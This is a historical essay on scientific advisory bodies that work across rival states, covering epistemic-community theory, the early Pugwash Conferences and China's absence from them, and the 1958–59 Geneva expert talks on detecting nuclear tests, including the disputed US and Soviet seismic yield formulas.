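# Scientific advisory bodies across borders during international disputes, from Pugwash to AI safety

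## What cross-border scientific bodies do and how a dispute threatens them

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts who gather or review technical evidence for policymakers. Many draw members from several countries, and some have kept working while those countries' governments were in open dispute. American and Soviet scientists met to discuss nuclear weapons through much of the Cold War. Climate researchers from around the world review the evidence on warming for governments that disagree about whether and how to respond. Since 2023, scientists and officials have been building comparable arrangements for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a field led by the United States and China, which are strategic rivals.

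Governments turn to these bodies because on some questions they cannot work out their own interests without technical help. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) traces the demand for expert advice to two kinds of uncertainty. A state's success may depend on what other states choose to do, or the state may be able to estimate the consequences of its choices only partly. His examples are avoiding nuclear war and protecting the ozone layer. Officials facing such uncertainty need specialists to explain how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from acting on it.

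### Four kinds of body

In an *unofficial dialogue*, scientists from opposing countries meet privately to discuss a problem. The best-known case is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began bringing together scientists from both Cold War blocs in 1957. The organisers invited people as individuals, not as government representatives (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*).

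An *official expert group* consists of experts sent by governments to settle technical questions for a negotiation. One such group met in Geneva in 1958 to judge whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. Members work under instructions, which is an odd position for a researcher. The German physicist Klaus Gottstein, in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* (2003), recalls a similar adjustment when he became science attaché at his country's embassy in Washington. The ambassador signed his reports and could reword them, and officials in Bonn decided who else would see them. Gottstein still thinks scientists are useful in a delegation because they learn to form their own view of a case, even where their instructions prevent them from voicing it.

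An *assessment panel* reviews published research and tells governments what is known and how certain it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the standard example.

*Joint measurement* means collecting or analysing data together, using instruments, formats and rules agreed beforehand. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, scientists in dozens of countries made coordinated observations of the Earth and its atmosphere. Barrett's *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* describes China's plans for it, which listed stations across the country to record cosmic rays, geomagnetism, air flow and solar activity.

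These kinds of bodies overlap in practice. Pugwash was a dialogue, but according to Kraft and colleagues, data on radioactive fallout shared at its meetings also improved scientists' understanding of the danger.

### Tracks and personal capacity

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), in an explainer on unofficial diplomacy, distinguishes three forms. Track I is ordinary diplomacy, in which officials negotiate on behalf of governments. Track 1.5 includes both private experts and officials who attend unofficially. Track II includes no officials. Talks can move between tracks. Those that produced the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began on Track II and finished on Track I.

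According to USIP's practitioners, Track 1.5 lets officials go beyond their talking points, try out a policy idea before anyone has to defend it, and keep talking if the formal negotiation collapses. Track II can be franker because no officials take part. The practitioners think both work best with some connection to formal policy, since otherwise the ideas have no way to reach policymakers.

*Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of the research for USIP by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), describes what the scholar Herman Kraft named the autonomy dilemma. Participants close to their governments have better information and more influence, but they also think less critically.

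People who take part in a *personal capacity* do so as individuals and do not represent a government or employer. This makes it easier for governments to accept their attendance, since a government concedes nothing when one of its citizens goes to a meeting. But participants may be less free than the phrase suggests. Communist countries sent official delegations of scientists to Pugwash, and Kraft and colleagues cite a scholar who doubted in 1971 that the conferences consistently counted as non-governmental. Kraft and colleagues think Western participants' ties to their own governments should be questioned too.

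### Epistemic communities

Why would experts from rival states agree about anything? The most influential answer in political science is the idea of an epistemic community, which Haas defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
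- standards for judging whether a piece of knowledge in their field is valid;
- a common policy project, or set of practices directed at the problem.

This is a stricter test than shared faith in the scientific method because, as Haas points out, people with that faith can still interpret ambiguous data differently. An American and a Soviet seismologist might agree entirely on how shock waves travel through rock but want different treaties.

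In the mechanism he proposes, officials facing an unfamiliar problem ask specialists for advice. The specialists define the problem and so shape what the officials take their country's interest to be. Some of them gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. If members of the same community advise several governments, those governments' policies tend to converge, and the cooperation may outlast the balance of power that first produced it.

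Haas's contributors tested this by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. In one case, nuclear arms control, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that an American community of specialists played a key part in spreading the idea internationally, and that this community was really several factions with some common ground and the same opponents. A network can apparently have influence with much less unity than the definition implies.

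Haas acknowledged that how far states follow expert advice still depends heavily on the distribution of power between them. A study in his collection, on British and American economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters at some distance from political controversy. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use experts in a dispute, since the subject of a dispute is by definition close to the controversy. The evidence for the theory is also narrow. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research had looked only at groups of scientists, usually in single cases. The theory may not apply to Pugwash, which Kraft and colleagues think resembled an international non-governmental organisation more than an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

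### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Agreement among experts is of little use if the people they advise ignore it. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that scientific advice needs three qualities before anyone acts on it. It is *credible* if the audience thinks it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is *relevant* (the paper's word is "salient") if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It is *legitimate* if the audience thinks the process was fair and took its interests and circumstances into account.

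All three are judgements by a particular audience, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. Cash and colleagues also think that advice fails if it falls below a threshold on any one of them, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, answered questions that were of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC took great care over peer review and the vetting of its participants, but participants from developing countries began to object that too few of its scientists and perspectives came from their part of the world.

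Raising one quality can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Scientists who exclude officials protect their credibility but may answer questions that are of no use to them. A panel that excludes sceptics and unorthodox experts may look more rigorous to some readers and less fair to others. Widening the membership to make it fairer can leave the question too vague to produce a useful answer. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2014) later examined these trade-offs in a separate study, *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*.

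The conflict is not inevitable, because bringing in scientists from a neglected region may add missing knowledge and better questions as well as fairness. Cash and colleagues describe an example from south-west Nebraska, where farmers, state officials and federal geologists built a model of a shrinking aquifer together. Farmers and officials said which policies they wanted the model to test, while the geologists kept their own peer review. A local water manager and a county adviser carried messages between them, and both answered to more than one of the parties. In the late 1990s, water managers in parts of Texas without such go-betweens wanted to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade anyone.

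Cash and colleagues drew on cases in water management, El Niño forecasting, farm research and fisheries. None of these involved governments that regarded each other as enemies, so the framework applies to international disputes largely by analogy. The problem may be worse in those disputes, because people who cannot check the science themselves judge it by who took part and which organisation ran the process. A participant or organisation that reassures one side may alarm the other.

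### How a dispute does damage

The simplest damage is that members cannot attend, or their governments will not let them. The People's Republic of China prepared for the International Geophysical Year for a long time, then withdrew in the summer of 1957 after the rival government in Taiwan joined at the last minute. Barrett writes that the US government had encouraged Taiwan to join with this outcome in mind. The Chinese meteorologist Zhu Kezhen and the international organisers tried and failed to find a compromise that would let both take part.

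Members may also repeat their government's position. Barrett's article *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* uses Chinese archives to show that senior Communist Party officials helped choose the scientists who went to Pugwash between 1957 and 1964, shaped their message and set their objectives. One aim was to win over sympathetic foreigners. Another, in 1960, was possibly to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Scientists directed this way might still carry messages between governments, but their colleagues had less reason to treat what they said as independent judgement.

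In other cases the body meets but a government withholds data. The WHO (2025), the United Nations health agency, reported that its advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 had met 52 times in various formats. The agency had asked China for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had shared none of this with the agency or the group.

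Finally, a state can leave or stop paying. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations, including the IPCC. A panel can continue without one member, but it has to replace the lost funding and has a weaker claim to speak to all sides.

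### What it means to have kept working

People who say that a scientific channel survived a dispute may mean any of four things:

1. The body met.
2. It exchanged real evidence, meaning data, methods or results that the other side lacked and could examine.
3. It agreed findings.
4. It affected a decision.

A body can reach a later level without fully reaching an earlier one. The WHO's COVID-19 group met often but did not get the evidence it most wanted. It still published a conclusion that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals to people, while the agency's director-general said that all hypotheses had to stay on the table. An unofficial dialogue might change one well-placed adviser's mind without producing any agreed findings. Meeting also has some value in itself. Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash for many years, wrote in 1958 that holding the meetings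 mattered as much as the subjects they covered.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Although it is usually easy to establish that a body met, it is very hard to show that it affected a decision, partly because influence can be indirect. Kraft and colleagues distinguish a direct effect on state policy from an indirect effect on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy. They think Pugwash arguably had an indirect effect and may also have had a direct one. Many of the records that could settle the matter remain classified, and informal conversations often left no record.

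Even a small transfer of information can take a historian a lot of work to trace. In June 1956 the British committee for the Geophysical Year received details of China's observing stations. Barrett pieced together the route from scattered papers. Zhu had met the British biologist Amicia Young at a left-wing scientists' congress in Beijing, she took the details home, and an official of the Royal Society passed them to the committee. An argument that changed a general's mind about missiles would be much harder to trace than this list of observatories, which nobody was trying to hide.

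Timing also makes it harder to tell whether a dialogue changed policy. Fisher and colleagues cite research on South-east Asia which argues that unofficial ideas are most likely to reach policy when decision makers are already looking for new ones. In those conditions, a dialogue might get credit for a policy change that would have happened anyway.

Fisher and colleagues found that the evidence on whether dialogues reach policy comes mostly from single case studies. Researchers have good reason to pick a famous success for these, and participants write much of the history. Gottstein, who took part in Pugwash, credits it with helping to lay the groundwork for five arms control treaties between 1963 and 1993. His chapter draws on a description issued by Pugwash's London office. He may be right about some of the treaties, and historians have examined the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences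 most closely. Comparisons that include disappointing cases are rarer. In one of the few, Cuhadar studied four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues and found that they were less successful when their ideas reached only one of the two governments, however close the participants were to the people in charge.

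## Pugwash brings scientists from both blocs together, 1955–1962

In Stalin's last years, Soviet scientists had almost no way to discuss nuclear weapons with Western colleagues. Pugwash began to change this, as historians describe in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). In that collection, Geoffrey Roberts writes that the Soviet government forbade contact with foreigners, except by activists in the communist-aligned peace movement. The few remaining contacts therefore ran largely through organisations that Western governments regarded as Soviet fronts, and anyone who proposed an East–West meeting of scientists could expect the same suspicion.

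Stalin died in March 1953, and the restrictions began to loosen. A year later, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in a test code-named Castle Bravo. It spread radioactive fallout much further than planners had expected, and the scientists who had opposed the arms race since the 1940s found a wider audience.

### The manifesto

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie turned this alarm into a public appeal, although they disagreed about most things. Russell was a firm anti-communist, while Joliot-Curie was a Communist and president of the World Peace Council, which depended heavily on Soviet money. According to one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, Russell said he wanted to work with him precisely because of their political differences. Russell thought a statement would have no effect unless people from every political camp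 signed it.

They argued for months about what to do first. Joliot-Curie wanted an international conference. Russell preferred a short statement by a few very eminent people, because a conference would be slow to organise, run into visa problems and produce disagreements that blurred the message. Russell invited the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobel'tsyn to sign. Skobel'tsyn submitted his reply to the Communist Party leadership for approval before sending it, and asked for changes to the text and a meeting of the signatories.

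The Russell–Einstein Manifesto appeared on 9 July 1955. It warned that nuclear war could end human life and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger. Albert Einstein had agreed to sign shortly before he died in April. Of the eleven signatories, only the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld worked in the Eastern bloc.

### From Delhi to Nova Scotia

The first plan was to meet in India. The British physicist Cecil Powell talked to Indian scientists and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru early in 1956, then proposed a small meeting just before the Indian Science Congress of January 1957. By October the organisers had invited about thirty scientists, of whom about twenty had accepted.

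*Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) attributes the failure of this plan to the Suez crisis of that autumn, which made travel precarious. The Soviet invasion of Hungary came at the same time. But in a December 1956 letter quoted by Roberts, Eric Burhop, the physicist who did much of the organising, gave money as the main reason and the two crises as a further difficulty. Burhop was writing at the time and to allies, so his account is probably the better guide.

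The meeting needed £8,000. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another organiser, would not take even £500 from the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a left-wing body in which Burhop was active. Rotblat believed, perhaps rightly, that any visible link to the federation would keep Americans away, but refusing its money made the shortage of funds worse.

A few days after the manifesto appeared, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist who had made his fortune in Ohio, offered to host a conference in his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. He declined to pay for one in India. Russell and Rotblat had no other sponsor, so they accepted his original offer, and 22 scientists from ten countries met at Pugwash in July 1957. Burhop attended as support staff. He kept his name off the closing statement because he thought that listing it beside Powell's would make the British group look too left-wing.

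Burhop reported that Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist who led the Soviet delegation, seemed very pleased with the result, while fellow delegate Skobel'tsyn seemed to feel that it had been a long journey to achieve very little. A second conference remained uncertain until December, when the organisers met in London and set themselves the aims of influencing governments, giving scientists a channel to one another and educating the public.

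### The working rules

The organisers improvised most of their rules, usually in response to something that could wreck the meetings.

The organisers invited people in a personal capacity, "representing nobody but ourselves" as Rotblat put it, so nothing said at a conference committed a government. Pugwash also had no formal membership, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. This let the organisers stop inviting someone without expelling them. Kraft and Sachse regard the idea that scientists could set aside their national loyalties as a myth, since delegates took national positions at every conference. They also think Pugwash could not have managed without this myth. It gave scientists a reason to come and helped keep them there when the discussion turned hostile.

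Discussions were private and followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The organisers also set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations. This helped participants speak frankly, but closed meetings between citizens of hostile states also invite rumours of secret deals. At first the organisers tried to prevent this by alternating small private conferences with larger, more public ones. A small conference met at Lac Beauport, Quebec, in spring 1958. A larger one that September, in Kitzbühel and Vienna, Austria, ended with speeches to a big audience and the Vienna Declaration, a six-page public statement on ending war and the arms race and on the responsibilities of scientists.

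In 1959 they found a formula that lasted longer, "private but not secret". Past participants and heads of government received the proceedings, but journalists did not.

Eaton's office sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. Sachse reports that most Western respondents preferred small meetings on specific problems, while an overwhelming majority of Soviet respondents preferred large open meetings that would sway public opinion. The response rate was 83% in the Soviet Union and 20% in the West. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part of the survey, so the Soviet answers may reflect official policy as much as private opinion.

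A small Continuing Committee chose the conferences' locations, topics and guests. It began in December 1957 with five members: Russell, Rotblat, Powell, Skobel'tsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the United States. In 1958 it grew to nine, with three each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The equal numbers protected its claim to neutrality, and because it controlled the guest list, the committee could balance left and right among the Western scientists as well as East and West.

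The committee's members came to know one another well. Rotblat and Rabinowitch both became close to Topchiev, which helped when relations between their governments were bad. The arrangement also made Pugwash a closed circle with very few women. Its minutes were cursory, so historians know little about how it reached its decisions. In 1962 the committee gave some of its seats to Eastern Europe, Western Europe and Asia.

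From 1958 the committee also encouraged scientists to form national groups, and by 1962 there were ten. Each sent in an annual report and paid a fixed contribution to the central budget, which made Pugwash less dependent on a single donor. The groups could also adapt to politics at home. When American scientists found the name "Pugwash" embarrassing, the committee let each group shorten the conferences' full title as it liked.

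Pugwash seems to have made a habit, though not a rule, of timing meetings to coincide with larger scientific congresses. The Delhi plan depended on this timing. A congress gives participants an uncontroversial reason to travel, and someone else often pays their fare. In 1979, a Chinese physicist similarly suggested that large physics conferences would be a good place for private conversations with Pugwash scientists.

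The organisers also refused to register as a non-governmental organisation until 1991, because they thought formal status would limit their independence and slow them down in a crisis.

### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton alone funded the first two conferences. For the third, in Austria, he gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that donors provided for the Americans' travel. His assistant, Betty Royon, ran the secretariat, which processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and records at Lac Beauport alone. The 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, went ahead without Eaton's money or staff, and Rotblat thought it was poorly organised.

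But Eaton had strong political views and liked publicity. He praised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and told American television viewers in 1958 that their country's surveillance was more extensive than the Gestapo's had been. In 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. He also ran his own retreats at Pugwash on other subjects, and did nothing to stop newspapers from confusing them with the scientists' conferences.

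The American committee members wanted Eaton out to protect their own reputations, but also for a strategic reason. Rabinowitch told Rotblat in 1959 that Pugwash could mobilise scientists and public opinion whether or not it looked respectable. To carry messages between governments, however, it needed officials' trust. The advisers Rabinowitch hoped to attract would not come to something that resembled Eaton's personal peace campaign.

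The break has no single date because it happened in stages:

- In August 1959 Eaton hosted the scientists at Pugwash for the last time.
- In June 1960 the Continuing Committee agreed to reduce his role and replace Royon, while avoiding a formal rupture that might turn him into an enemy.
- On 13 September 1960 a news agency reported that "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow. The three American members responded with a public letter saying that Eaton had neither founded the conferences nor decided their content, and that he could attend in future only as a guest.

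Barrett's chapter in the Kraft and Sachse collection emphasises the copies of the letter sent to newspapers, while Sachse concentrates on the copy in the *Bulletin*, which she dates to the October issue in her text and the November issue in a note. The two accounts are compatible. The Americans went public in the autumn of 1960, some months after the committee had privately decided to distance itself from him.

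Topchiev thought his colleagues were overreacting and that a good press officer could have corrected any false impressions. He went along with them because the Soviet side wanted to reach people with influence in Washington. Eaton did attend the Moscow conference that November, under rules that barred anyone there from issuing publicity without the committee's consent.

### Meeting through the crises

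American politics contributed more than Soviet behaviour to the longest gap between conferences in these years. The committee had planned the Moscow conference for April 1960 but moved it to September because too few suitable Americans accepted to match the Soviet delegation. In May, a summit in Paris collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. Over the summer, several Americans withdrew because they feared being attacked at home for going to Moscow during a presidential election. The conference opened in late November, after the vote.

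The delay turned out to be useful because Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who would soon become advisers to President Kennedy, came to Moscow and made contact with Soviet officials before the new administration took office. According to Sachse, most participants from both sides thought the conference was a great success.

In September 1961 the scientists met at Stowe, Vermont, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, ending a pause that had lasted since 1958. Rotblat later wrote that the news "cast a deep shadow over the gathering". That year working groups became a regular part of the programme, giving smaller groups time to examine technical problems in detail. Several senior American scientists who had advised the government, including Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, attended at least one of the conferences held in 1961 and 1962.

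Pugwash's two conferences of 1962, in Cambridge and London, had ended before the Cuban missile crisis began in October. The London conference ended with a proposal for sealed seismic stations to help police a test ban. Sachse argues that personal contacts made through Pugwash helped sustain efforts to stop nuclear testing through the crises over Paris, Berlin and Cuba. She gives the example of Wiesner and Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958. The example shows that well-placed people knew each other, but not that any message between them changed what either government did during the missile crisis. The two governments also had other unofficial channels, including the American Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962.

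### The propaganda charge

Critics saw this contact as a success for Moscow. Kraft and colleagues describe a body of writing that treats scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, or as a direct threat to Western democracies. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security made a similar accusation, claiming that communists had exploited the Pugwash conferences.

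Much of the factual case is sound. Soviet participants needed their leaders' permission to attend. The state selected them for political reliability, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Vladimir Pavlichenko, a translator who worked for the KGB, accompanied them to conferences and committee meetings and limited what they could say. Soviet leaders liked to call Pugwash a "movement" and counted it among the "peace-loving forces" they supported around the world. The organisers had also played down the role of Burhop's federation in setting up the first conference, although they did this to attract Americans rather than to help Moscow.

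Kraft and Sachse concede most of these facts but draw a different conclusion. The Western organisers knew that their Soviet colleagues answered to the state and valued them partly for that reason. Kraft and Sachse draw on what the political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls the paradox of state strength. Western scientists were free to criticise their governments but often had trouble getting a hearing, while Soviet scientists had little freedom to criticise but worked in a centralised system that gave people such as Topchiev direct access to the Kremlin. An argument that persuaded Topchiev could therefore reach decision makers faster than one that persuaded Rotblat, whom British officials regarded as an outsider.

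Events in 1960 also suggest that Moscow wanted more than propaganda. Large public conferences would have been best for propaganda, and Eaton was the ideal host for them. The Soviet committee members nevertheless agreed to private meetings and to restrictions on Eaton in return for access to American advisers, which they presumably valued more than publicity.

The charge of official control also applies, in a milder form, to the West. The British government had first seen the conferences as communist front gatherings and was still unsure about them in 1959. It then asked John Cockcroft, a senior nuclear official, to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for Moscow. Sachse found that the Foreign Office later tried to influence who went and what they said. British scientists could refuse such advice at much less risk than Soviet ones. Still, as Pugwash became more useful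 to governments, it became harder for participants on either side to claim that they spoke only for themselves.

### China's absence and return

China had taken part from the beginning. Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University, attended the first conference, was the only Chinese participant at two others and led a delegation to Moscow in 1960. China then stayed away for 25 years.

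In his chapter for Kraft and Sachse, Barrett uses Chinese foreign ministry files to explain why. Chinese officials had already decided before the Moscow conference that American, Soviet and British interests dominated Pugwash. They sent a delegation mainly to keep up the appearance of friendship with the Soviet Union, and that reason disappeared as the two countries fell out. The Eaton affair made matters worse. Because Eaton had called for better relations with China, the public letter that reassured Washington had the opposite effect in Beijing, where officials cited it in 1962 as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

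Official invitations went unanswered, and individuals looked for other ways to reach Chinese scientists. The most important of these individuals was Dorothy Hodgkin, a British chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1964. She had left-wing friends with links to China, had visited the country in 1959 and first attended a Pugwash conference in 1962. Her husband worked in Ghana, where China had an influential ambassador, Huang Hua. In 1965 Hodgkin and the American biophysicist Alexander Rich planned for Ghana's academy of sciences to host Chinese and Western scientists without using the Pugwash name. The Continuing Committee approved the plan, but it collapsed when a coup overthrew Ghana's president in February 1966. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed in any case, because the Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and China's new atomic bomb, and Chinese officials would have recognised who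 was behind the invitation.

Hodgkin visited Zhou in Beijing in 1972 and became president of Pugwash three years later. The hardest test of their connection came in February 1979, when China invaded northern Vietnam. The head of the Soviet Pugwash committee wanted the leadership to appeal to the Chinese government. Hodgkin and her colleagues were wary of being used in the Sino-Soviet quarrel, and proposed that scientists from the countries involved meet in London. Zhou would discuss only the conflict between Vietnam and Cambodia, a Vietnamese ambassador wanted Chinese troops to withdraw first, and the meeting never took place.

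That July, Zhou visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and colleagues arranged for Pugwash's secretary-general, Martin Kaplan, to run into him in the canteen. Zhou took Kaplan aside, supposedly to explain that he was too busy to meet, and they talked for less than eight minutes. He was franker than he had ever been in his letters, which passed through official hands. He said that an immediate return would cause great difficulties, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. Small meetings on a particular dispute, he said, were unlikely to attract Chinese scientists.

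China returned in July 1985, when Zhou led a delegation to a large conference in Campinas, Brazil. By then China had begun to repair relations with the Soviet Union and was preparing a campaign for a United Nations year of peace. Zhou's speech largely restated government policy. He later joined the Pugwash council, and Beijing hosted the annual conference in 1991.

The order of events suggests that changes in Chinese politics mattered more than the scientists' persistence, though Barrett gives both equal credit for this history. Every attempt to bring China back failed until its government had its own reasons to return. Personal ties helped too, but less. Through Zhou, Pugwash learned what sort of invitation Beijing might accept, and by 1985 Zhou was senior enough to argue for accepting one.

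## Government experts disagree over detecting nuclear tests, 1958–1963

In 1958, the nuclear powers sent scientists to Geneva to work out how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Unlike the participants at Pugwash, these scientists formed an official expert group, and diplomats then based their negotiations on what the group had agreed.

President Eisenhower proposed that experts first agree on a monitoring system, and he would not open political talks until they had. The United States had argued since 1946 that an arms agreement was worthless without a way to check it, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. As Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Khrushchev at first refused. He said that technical experts could not solve a political problem, and that the Americans were looking for a way to delay ending the tests.

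Khrushchev gave in and accepted technical talks in May 1958, after Eisenhower wrote that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the two governments read this phrase differently. Soviet officials took it to mean that a treaty would follow and that the experts would only fill in the details. The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

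The Eisenhower administration also wanted to reduce public pressure against the tests it had planned for that summer, and to see whether Moscow would accept any controls, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which drew on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved. Technical talks suited a divided government as well, because supporters and opponents of a ban could both agree to them.

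### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts held 30 sessions between 1 July and 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that he did not expect his delegation to need political guidance, and he sent only three fairly junior diplomats as observers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

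Tests in the air and the oceans caused less disagreement than tests underground. The scientists agreed that sound waves and radio signals could reveal them, but argued longer about collecting radioactive debris. The Western side wanted to use aircraft, which Soviet officials associated with spying. After several weeks the Soviet delegation accepted sampling flights over a country's territory, provided that the country supplied the aircraft and the route was fixed in advance.

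Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, counts this as the first of three major Soviet concessions. The others were accepting 15 to 20 staffed posts on Soviet soil and, in principle, inspections. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a system it could cheat. According to Scoville, the Western representatives who discussed the question had all changed their minds by the end. The Soviet scientists had kept pressing for a system that could detect tests as small as one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), which a government planning to cheat would have had little reason to want.

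Neither side would say how well its own detectors worked. But Evgenii Fedorov, who led the Soviet experts, once announced that his country had detected 32 explosions in the American test series then under way in the Pacific. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed, so they concluded that he had obtained the number some other way, perhaps by having ships listen to their communications.

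Underground tests were much harder to detect. If an explosion is deep enough to trap its debris, the only signal that reaches distant stations is a seismic wave, which earthquakes also produce. The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by "first motion". An explosion pushes rock in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upwards at every station. An earthquake should move it upwards at some stations and downwards at others. The Western scientists wanted clear readings from five stations for each event.

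The experts had only one underground nuclear explosion to extrapolate from, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, fired in Nevada in September 1957. The Soviet scientists wanted to supplement it with theory and data from TNT explosions. Scoville recalls the Soviet Nobel laureate Semenov saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

The delegations discussed three designs for a worldwide network of control posts:

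| Design | Control posts | Share of underground events it could identify (Western estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | 5% at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5, 90% at 20 |
| American calculation | about 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| British compromise | 160–170 on land, about 10 ships | 90% at 5 kilotons, few at 1 |

To choose between these designs, the experts had to make a political judgement about how large a secret test a government could tolerate missing. James Fisk, the physicist who led the Western side, asked Washington whether the British design carried an acceptable risk and got no answer. He suggested a report describing the strengths and weaknesses of all three designs, but Fedorov would sign only a report that recommended one. On 11 August the two sides settled on a network like the British one, with 170 to 180 posts in all.

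The experts' agreed report called a workable control system technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". They expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that the network could not distinguish from a five-kiloton test. They wrote that the control organisation "can" send inspectors to the sites of these events, which left open whether a country could refuse them.

### New data from Nevada

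Eisenhower offered to start negotiating on 31 October 1958 and to stop testing for a year from that date. Before then, all three nuclear powers tested heavily. The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. Barth counts seven, of which five produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight and think only the two largest, Logan and Blanca, were good enough for judging the system. The new data greatly increased knowledge of underground tests.

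In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that detection would be harder than the experts had thought. Ground noise obscured first motion more than expected, so a usable signal had to be three times as strong as the background instead of twice. American seismologists had also lowered their estimate of the Rainier test's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, although each figure had a margin of error of 0.4. If a given explosion makes a weaker signal, more earthquakes resemble it. The Americans now thought the Geneva network would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons.

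Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. The 1958 report had become the technical foundation for a treaty, and to them the Americans seemed to be withdrawing from what they had signed. An American panel under physicist Lloyd Berkner reported in March that much of the lost capability could be recovered, for example by putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10.

The Soviet government finally agreed to another meeting of scientists, Technical Working Group 2, which met in Geneva in November and December 1959. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations. The American scientists had instructions to update the 1958 estimates. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' behaviour that the Soviet scientists could not agree to anything that made the 1958 system look less effective.

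### Two formulas for the same explosions

The central quarrel was about how strong a seismic signal an explosion of a given size produces. The American seismologist Carl Romney and his Soviet counterpart Yurii Riznichenko started from largely the same explosions and arrived at different formulas. If M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, with logarithms to base 10, the formulas were:

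- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

| Yield | US formula | Soviet formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |
| 45 kilotons | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |

The lines meet where one third of log Y equals 0.55, at about 45 kilotons. The two delegations therefore agreed about a bomb of that size, several times larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. They disagreed about small tests, which a country trying to cheat would be most likely to conduct.

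Half a unit of magnitude matters because weak earthquakes are so common. Lowering the magnitude threshold by one unit increases the number of earthquakes above it roughly tenfold, so lowering it by 0.55 multiplies the number by about 3.5. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviet scientists first said 7,400, roughly the number expected from the difference between the formulas. In their final report they said 3,000, which is too low to be explained by the formulas alone.

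The earthquake counts were also uncertain. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress the following spring that only California and New Zealand had good figures for small earthquakes. Applying those figures to the Soviet Union introduced an uncertainty larger than the entire change caused by the Hardtack data. He thought Americans had probably made too much of the issue.

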